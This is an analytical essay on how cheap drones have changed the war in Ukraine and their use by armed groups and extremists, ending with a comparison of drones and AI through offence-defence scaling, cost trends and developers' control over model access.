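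Suppose ten vehicles drive forward together. Each can stop one drone and is disabled by two hits. If forty drones arrive, thirty get through, enough to disable fifteen vehicles, so all ten are lost before they can fire at anyone. If only two had been within reach, the same forty drones could have disabled only those two. Davis concludes that troops must stay dispersed, come together briefly to take an objective, and then disperse again.

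This penalty applies in principle to both sides, but it has fallen harder on attackers because they have to leave cover and defenders often don't. *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine*, a July 2026 analysis by the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza, points out that a basement can be enough to protect defenders from the small warheads drones carry. Neither army can clear the other's drone operators from a wide area, and an advance of a hundred metres can take days or weeks to prepare. OSW cites Ukrainian military sources who say that about a dozen operators with enough drones can hold several kilometres of front that once needed dozens of soldiers in trenches.

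Russia has adapted by attacking with a handful of soldiers at a time, but its losses have continued to rise. Rushton (2026), in *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again*, reports record monthly losses in October 2026 and 2,980 losses on 8 November. Drones are only part of the explanation. The 1st Azov Corps, a Ukrainian formation, told Rushton that Russian commanders with a deadline for taking a place cannot call off a failing attack.

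Weather still gives attackers some protection. When Russian troops advanced under fog towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk on 13 November, a day of heavy attacks, the Ukrainian drone forces' daily count of soldiers hit fell by more than a third, from 688 to 437 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*). It's unclear from one day's figures how much of the drop was due to the fog.

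### Russian drones on Ukrainian supply roads

The Institute for the Study of War has the best evidence that drones can help an attacker. It found that Russian drone crews were systematically striking the roads behind the Ukrainian front from the winter and spring of 2025, and that Russian troops then made notable advances towards Pokrovsk, Kostiantynivka and other towns. In July, Ukraine closed parts of the highway between Dobropillia and Kramatorsk to civilians because of the drones, although the road ran 25 to 54 kilometres from the fighting. A soldier reported that two or three vehicles were being hit every day on one of the last two supply routes into Pokrovsk.

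Defenders in a basement may be safe from most drones, but they still need food, ammunition, replacements and a way to evacuate their wounded. Once Russian drones could reach the roads, Ukrainian troops received fewer supplies and stayed at the front longer without relief. Russian infantry could then advance against weakened positions. Air forces have long attacked supply lines to weaken defenders, but in Ukraine air defences had kept both sides' aircraft from doing so. OSW also credits Russian drones guided by fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed, with an important part in driving Ukraine out of Russia's Kursk region in early 2025.

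The institute calls the effects partial and the link with the advances likely, and it relies heavily on Ukrainian soldiers, who had good reason to warn of a new danger. Even so, its evidence shows that cheap drones can help attackers as well as defenders, though not that they have brought back fast offensives. Zagorodnyuk, writing eight months later, still thought the current phase favoured defence, and Meduza described a stalemate in July 2026. Drones have helped Russia wear down towns over months, with artillery and glide bombs doing much of the preparation.

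### What a hit costs

The political scientist Dominika Kunertova's *Embracing Drone Diversity* (2025) puts the price of an FPV drone at less than $500, compared with about $600 for a basic US Army mortar round. But some drones miss or fail to destroy their targets, which raises the cost of each success. At $500 per drone and OSW's accuracy figure of 70%, each hit costs about $714. If 60–80% of strikes fail to destroy their targets, each target destroyed costs between $1,250 and $2,500. At the one-in-ten success rate that Davis uses for caution, each costs $5,000.

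That is still very cheap if the target is a tank. Davis calculates that one Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 FPVs, which would destroy thirteen targets even if only one in ten succeeded. But if the target is a motorcycle, the attacker may be spending more than the motorcycle is worth. None of these sums includes the reconnaissance drone, the crew or their training. Total spending is also large. OSW reports that Ukraine set aside about $18.5 billion for domestically made drones in 2025 and added around $5 billion in July.

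For one-way attack drones, the defender's costs matter more. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, puts a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000 and the newer interceptor drones at around $1,000. It puts an AIM-120, a missile Ukraine fires from Western air-defence batteries, at over $1 million. Meduza puts a guided rocket fired from aircraft at under $30,000. The table shows how much the defender spends for each dollar the attacker spends, which is Jervis's second measure. It assumes that every shot hits, which favours the defender.

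| What the defender fires at a Shahed | Price per shot | Defender's cost per dollar of attack |
|---|---|---|
| AIM-120 missile | over $1 million | more than $20 to $50 |
| Guided rocket | under $30,000 | less than $0.60 to $1.50 |
| Interceptor drone | about $1,000 | $0.02 to $0.05 |

Whether an attacking drone is good value therefore depends on what the defender uses to stop it. Interceptors can miss fairly often and still cost less than the drones they destroy. If only one in five hit, the defender would spend $5,000 for each Shahed brought down, a quarter of the Shahed's lowest price. Interception also raises the attacker's costs. If a defence stopped nine Shaheds in ten, Russia would spend $200,000 to $500,000 for each one that got through.

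Kostiuk and colleagues stress that interceptors work only with radar, software and people to direct them, and Meduza notes that their short range means a large country needs huge numbers of trained crews. But Ukraine already uses drones against drones on a large scale. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Ukrainian defenders have neutralized more than 350,000 enemy UAVs* (2026), credits its drone units with more than 320,000 of the Russian drones brought down by late September, mostly reconnaissance and front-line types. Drone units, mobile gun teams and army aircraft together shot down another 31,000 Shahed-type drones.

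A bad cost-exchange ratio can still be worth accepting. Kostiuk and colleagues write that Ukraine used scarce missiles in 2022 to prevent tens of millions of dollars in damage. Firing a $1 million missile at a $20,000 drone is worthwhile if it saves a $20 million power installation. But the defender is in trouble when drones arrive faster than factories can replace the missiles. Russia launched 44,228 one-way attack drones in the first ten months of 2025, according to a Ukrainian lecturer on air defence cited by Kostiuk and colleagues.

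When 19 Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Dutch F-35s fired missiles costing nearly $2 million each at decoys worth about $10,000. Each missile cost about 200 times as much as its target, and a decoy does little damage if it lands. But if pilots assumed that every drone was a decoy, they would eventually let an armed one through.

### Russian bombers and Gulf bases

Ukraine's strike on Russia's bomber bases shows how strongly costs can favour an attacker using cheap drones. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several air bases deep inside Russia with small drones that its agents had smuggled into the country. The SBU said it had used 117 drones, hit 41 aircraft and done about $7 billion of damage. American officials thought that about 20 aircraft were hit and about ten destroyed. Even if each drone cost $10,000 and the American count is right,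 Ukraine spent roughly $120,000 on drones for each aircraft destroyed. Many of those aircraft were of types that Russia no longer builds.

The drones were probably the smallest part of what the raid required. The SBU prepared for about a year and a half and had to run a secret operation thousands of kilometres from Kyiv. It also needed extremely valuable targets that were standing in the open. Like the story of the Russian column, the raid is a good example of Suleyman's asymmetry but does not show that invaders have an advantage.

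Even the richest armed forces in the world faced the cost problem when Iran attacked in 2026. Zagorodnyuk writes that Iran used large numbers of Shahed-type drones against American forces and against the bases and infrastructure of US allies across the Middle East, often exposing the limits of advanced air defences. Defenders frequently used far more expensive weapons to shoot the drones down. Zagorodnyuk gives no counts of launches or hits, so his account is better evidence about cost than about how much damage Iran did.

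The defenders were already looking for cheaper weapons. According to Meduza, American forces protected bases with rapid-fire guns whose rounds cost a few dollars each and also used the guided rockets in the table, and Ukraine offered interceptor drones to Gulf states. Iran still relied heavily on expensive ballistic missiles because cheap drones carry too little explosive to destroy hardened targets.

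### Is this a revolution in military affairs?

Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), judged in *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) that drones had not brought about a revolution in military affairs, meaning a change in technology and organisation large enough to alter how wars are fought and who can win them. Her CNAS report covers the war up to August 2023. She found that artillery still dominated, that drones mattered most for finding its targets, and that their small warheads kept their effects local. People still piloted nearly all of them, few were linked in broad networks, and each side copied the other's successes too quickly for either to gain a decisive edge.

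Part of that evidence is now out of date. Drones cause at least half of Russian casualties by Ukraine's own count, Ukraine has made them a separate branch of its forces, and those forces have used DELTA at every level since August 2025. Her points about human pilots and copying hold up better. Zagorodnyuk himself writes that most of the intelligence behind drone warfare is still human, and in 2025 Russia attacked supply roads with a kind of weapon that Ukraine had pioneered.

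Zagorodnyuk argues that the revolution has begun but is at an early stage. He judges this by whether established ways of fighting have stopped working, and he thinks two have. Controlling the sky with piloted aircraft no longer protects troops from low-flying drones, and massing forces for a breakthrough now gets them destroyed. He also points to brigades that modify their own drones in weeks or even days. As a former minister who now chairs a Ukrainian security think tank, he has an interest in persuading NATO that Ukraine's experience applies to it, but his argument that old methods have failed fits the evidence from the front.

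Mandle, a postdoctoral fellow at the US Army War College, applies the stricter test of whether drones have changed strategic outcomes. He finds that they have not, since millions of them have neither won the war for Ukraine nor made up for its shortage of soldiers. Davis, a US Army special operations colonel, takes a position between the two. He thinks the penalty for massing forces has permanently changed the character of war, but he expects tanks, artillery and infantry to keep their roles alongside drones.

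Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a revolution. The remaining factual question is how far Ukraine is a special case. OSW notes that a front of more than 1,200 kilometres, full of minefields and fortifications, already forces Russian troops to disperse, which makes them good targets for drones. Neither side controls the air. An army that did, and had plenty of guided bombs, might destroy drone crews and their supplies before a kill zone could form. Iran's attacks suggest that strong air power does not stop long-range drones, but they are little evidence of how FPVs would fare against a modern army on the ground.

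By autumn 2026 there was a strong case that drones had revolutionised how armies fight, but still only a weak one that they had changed who wins. Ukraine was recording more drone hits and higher Russian losses than ever, yet Russia could still choose to accept those losses and attack. Meduza advised countries that already have precision weapons to develop cheaper missiles and guided bombs, with drones as a supplement. It thought that every army planning an offensive would also need new defences against drones, and that nobody had yet built a system that worked well enough.

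## Armed groups, states and the step from drones to AI

Russia and Ukraine can lose hundreds of thousands of drones and keep using them because their factories make replacements. Suleyman's claim that power passes from states to small groups concerns people without such factories, many of whom now use drones too. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide, reports in its review *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) that 469 non-state armed groups used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025.

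The same review found that government forces took a direct part in 74% of violent events in 2025, the highest share since ACLED's coverage became global six years earlier. Little can be concluded from either figure, because a gang that once dropped a grenade from a drone counts as a drone user, and a government may be fighting a great deal because it is losing. It is more useful to ask what particular groups achieved with drones and what they needed to do it.

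### Volunteers and foreign sponsors

The Ukrainian state grew stronger by absorbing small groups. Aerorozvidka's volunteers gave its military the DELTA software, and small civilian workshops supplied many of its FPV drones. Don Rassler and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who study terrorism and technology, report in a March 2025 article for CTC West Point that Ukraine set aside $2 billion in 2024 for at least a million FPVs, and that by March of that year its forces were acquiring at least 50,000 a month. The volunteers probably came up with ideas faster than a ministry would have, but their ideas mattered on this scale because a government paid for them.

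The Houthis, who rule much of Yemen, have the most capable drones of any non-state group. They have struck Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Israel, and a UN panel put the range of one of their models at 1,500 kilometres. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage attribute the group's drone capability mainly to Iran, which provided designs, equipment and training. The Houthis also buy components from Chinese companies, and analysts think they want to depend less on Iran. They began as an insurgency and can now hit cities in other countries, which supports Suleyman's argument, but they also control territory and have Iran's backing.

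Both sides in Sudan's civil war also get their drones from abroad. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) cites ACLED's findings that Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt supply the army, while networks linked to the UAE supply the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. Drones killed at least 2,670 people there in 2025. Deaths rose by 600% in a year while attacks rose by 81%, so the average attack killed nearly four times as many people. Foreign sponsors armed rebels long before drones, as the United States did with anti-aircraft missiles in Afghanistan in the 1980s. Drones have made such help deadlier, but sponsors still decide who gets it.

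### Insurgents with commercial drones

Islamic State went further with drones than any other armed group without a state sponsor. At its peak in the spring of 2016, it carried out at least 60 to 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria, mostly with modified quadcopters. An American general said about 70 of its drones flew in one 24-hour period during the battle for Mosul in early 2017. The drones slowed Iraqi troops and made effective propaganda, but Islamic State lost the city that summer.

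Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage conclude that a group with no territory, no reliable supply chain and no help from a state will find it hard to keep up a large drone campaign. Islamic State, by contrast, held Mosul, with its factories and universities. It recruited technical specialists, standardised its munitions and bought technology from at least 16 companies in seven countries. One front company handled more than $500,000 of drone-related transactions in six months.

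Few later groups have come close to Islamic State's use of drones, even though drones have become cheaper and better since 2016. This suggests that price is not the main obstacle. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) reports more than 100 cases of drone violence in three years by JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, or about three a month. Some attacks in remote areas surely go unrecorded, but the gap with Islamic State is large. Colombia is a partial exception. Its defence ministry counted no drone attacks in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025, according to the Guardian, though that total covers several armed groups.

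The strongest evidence for Suleyman's argument is probably Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group that led the overthrow of Syria's government in December 2024. Its drones hit tanks, artillery and command posts ahead of its troops, and it made drone parts in its own workshops in Idlib. The *Washington Post* reported that Ukraine sent it about 150 FPV drones and 20 operators. Ukraine's own forces had been acquiring that many FPVs about every two hours, which suggests that a state can make a difference to an insurgent group by giving up very little. But HTS already governed a province and had an army, and drones alone are unlikely to explain why the Syrian forces collapsed in under two weeks.

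After Myanmar's military coup of 2021, resistance groups turned camera and farm drones into bombers. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) records more than 2,100 drone strike events by these groups from December 2021 onwards. In late 2023 an alliance of rebels used large numbers of drones to capture wide areas of northern Shan state, and in Kayah state fighters took a town without a firefight. In *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo attribute the rapid spread of drones to commercial parts, open-source knowledge and improvised workshops.

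The army then set up its own drone force with Chinese and Russian training, put jammers in almost all its major bases and asked China to block exports of parts to the rebels. The price of a farm drone roughly doubled, from $3,000 in 2023 to $6,250. One small group lost seven drones to jamming and went back to fighting on the ground. By mid-2025 ACLED thought the army might be about to gain a clear advantage in drones, but it had not retaken most of the ground it had lost. Cheap drones had helped the rebels for two or three years, and they kept much of what they won in that time. Knowledge of how to build drones spread freely among them, but they still relied on imported parts, which a government could stop at the border.

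### Extremists outside war zones

*The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a brief for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that violent plots using drones have increased sharply over five years. It gives examples rather than a total. In six of them, extremists in Western countries built attack drones or planned to use them. Three were in the United States and one each in Britain, Belgium and Australia. One dates from 2020, one from 2023, two from 2024 and two from 2025. With numbers this small, closer police attention could explain much of the increase.

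None of the six succeeded, and most ended in arrests. Paterson and Khalil concede that extremists' attempts "have so far fallen short", but warn against treating past failure as a limit on what they might do. So far, drones have been more useful to extremists for scouting than for attacks. The man who murdered 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in 2019 had used a drone to observe his targets, but he killed with guns. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage note that arming a commercial drone is still a serious hurdle for individuals, and that the attempt gives investigators a chance to catch them.

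### Could a small group threaten a city?

Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* that this record could soon be a poor guide. He thinks small autonomous drones could become weapons of mass destruction by combining abilities that already exist. He says armies still need human pilots largely because a drone in battle has to tell friend from enemy and see through camouflage and decoys. An attacker who wants to kill indiscriminately needs neither ability. He adds that jamming would do little against a drone that needs no radio link, and that a city is too big and cluttered for other defences to cover.

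Trucks and rifles have been available for decades, yet very few people attempt attacks like the one in Nice in 2016, when one man with a truck killed 86 people. A shortage of weapons therefore can't be what mainly holds terrorists back. Unlike a truck driver, a drone attacker can stay at a distance and may survive to attack again. This would matter most to an organisation with plenty of money and few recruits willing to die. But an attack on the scale Choussat describes would take thousands of working drones, and a group would have to buy, assemble and test them without anyone noticing. Choussat expects rogue states to find such weapons most useful, and thinks terrorists might get them through smuggling or from a state sponsor.

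Mass production makes that second route easier. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* reports that countries are producing and exporting these weapons much faster than before. The parts are also hard to embargo because many are ordinary commercial goods. Investigators who took apart four Iranian drones recovered in Ukraine found 495 components from more than 70 manufacturers.

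But the same factories give states an enormous lead over armed groups, which can use the industry's surplus but can't match its output. Hamas used more than 100 modified commercial drones in its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Ukraine reportedly produced an average of about 11,000 drones a day in 2025. Russia builds its own version of the Shahed, and the US Treasury says that Chinese factories have produced another long-range attack drone for it. The Chinese company DJI has about 70% of the world market in consumer drones.

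The Hamas attack also shows that small groups gain most from drones when they have surprise. Hamas used drones to knock out cameras and observation posts along the Gaza border, which delayed Israel's response while gunmen broke through. Because Israel was surprised, a hundred drones were enough for one morning. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage think a single attack or a short series with stockpiled drones is more likely than a long campaign. This seems the most realistic version of Suleyman's fear. AI could make such attacks worse by reducing the need for skilled pilots, though a group would still have to obtain the drones and explosives. One Ukrainian firm already has software that lets a single operator control up to seven drones.

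### When more investment helps the defender

Suleyman expects AI to repeat the pattern of drones on a larger scale. If AI increases the capabilities of attackers and defenders equally, the result depends on which side benefits more. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the side that benefits more can change as investment rises.

Their clearest example is about software flaws. Suppose a program has ten undiscovered flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them separately and at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, then on average A × (10 − D) / 10 of the attacker's flaws remain usable. The table shows the results when both make the same effort.

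| Flaws each side finds, out of ten | Flaws the attacker can expect to use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they seldom find the same flaws, so the attacker gains if both search more. Once the defender can find most of the flaws, further searching by both sides leaves the attacker fewer to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in their model of invasions. Small armies leave gaps in a front where an attacker can mass its troops, but if both armies keep growing, the defender eventually fills the gaps. The model is about soldiers, but it fits the drone war in Ukraine fairly well, since small drone crews there now fill gaps that once needed infantry.

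This works only if the defence wins wherever it is fully in place and the defender can cover everything. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target, an average of one missile will get through when ten are fired against ten interceptors, and a hundred will get through when a thousand are fired against a thousand. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought drones might be different, because defending drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but they called this far from certain.

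On one night in November 2024, Russia launched 188 drones at Ukraine, and 17 got past both the air defences and the jamming. At the same rate, 170 drones would get through in a raid ten times as large. Cheap interceptor drones have since made full coverage against drones more plausible, though probably not for civilian life in peacetime. Paterson and Khalil point out that each counter-drone system protects only a small area, while terrorists can choose almost any public gathering as a target.

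### How far AI resembles drones

The same reasoning gives different answers for different uses of AI. Software has a limited number of flaws, so AI tools that find nearly all of them could eventually favour the defender, provided that programmers don't introduce new ones faster. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which applies the scaling argument to companies with weak security, adds that defenders also have to invest, and many organisations may fail to do so. Biology looks worse for defenders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable AI model that still can't easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that finds offence already ahead in biosecurity and suggests AI may increase its lead.

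AI and drones differ most in the cost of copying them. Every FPV needs its own motors and battery, while another copy of a program costs almost nothing. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. FPVs cost a few hundred dollars in both 2024 and 2025.

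AI needs a physical supply of chips and electricity, above all to train the most advanced models. Running a finished model takes far less, and someone who has downloaded one doesn't need further shipments. Once a model is on thousands of computers, no government can withhold it to put pressure on an armed group, as China could with drone parts for Myanmar's rebels.

Defenders can also move faster in software. Myanmar's army needed about three years to catch up with the rebels' drones, whereas a company can send a security fix to millions of machines in a day, though some owners will be slow to install it. A new vaccine takes much longer than a software fix to develop and distribute.

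A developer can control access to a model more easily while it runs only on the developer's computers. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, June 2026). On 9 June the company released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). Defenders therefore had about two months' head start. Drone makers have much less control over a machine once they have sold it, and DJI announced in November 2025 that it would stop blocking flights in restricted areas and only warn users. But Anthropic's restriction was voluntary and brief, and a developer that publishes its model for download gives up this kind of control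 permanently.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether asking which side is ahead is useful, since the aim either way is to develop technology and policy that favor defenders. The head start for Mythos is one such policy, and nothing comparable happened when cheap drones spread.

The best argument for Suleyman's analogy is that drones and AI are both commercial technologies with many peaceful uses, and people who want to misuse them can learn from each other openly. Islamic State and the rebels in Myanmar began using drones without needing an arms company. The best argument against it is that armed groups were limited more by shortages of parts, money and trained people than by a lack of ideas, and AI relieves some of those shortages much more than others. Attackers who need a laboratory or a fleet of drones will still face most of the obstacles that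 stopped small groups from matching states. Attacks carried out entirely in software avoid many of those obstacles, so the drone wars offer little reassurance about such attacks.
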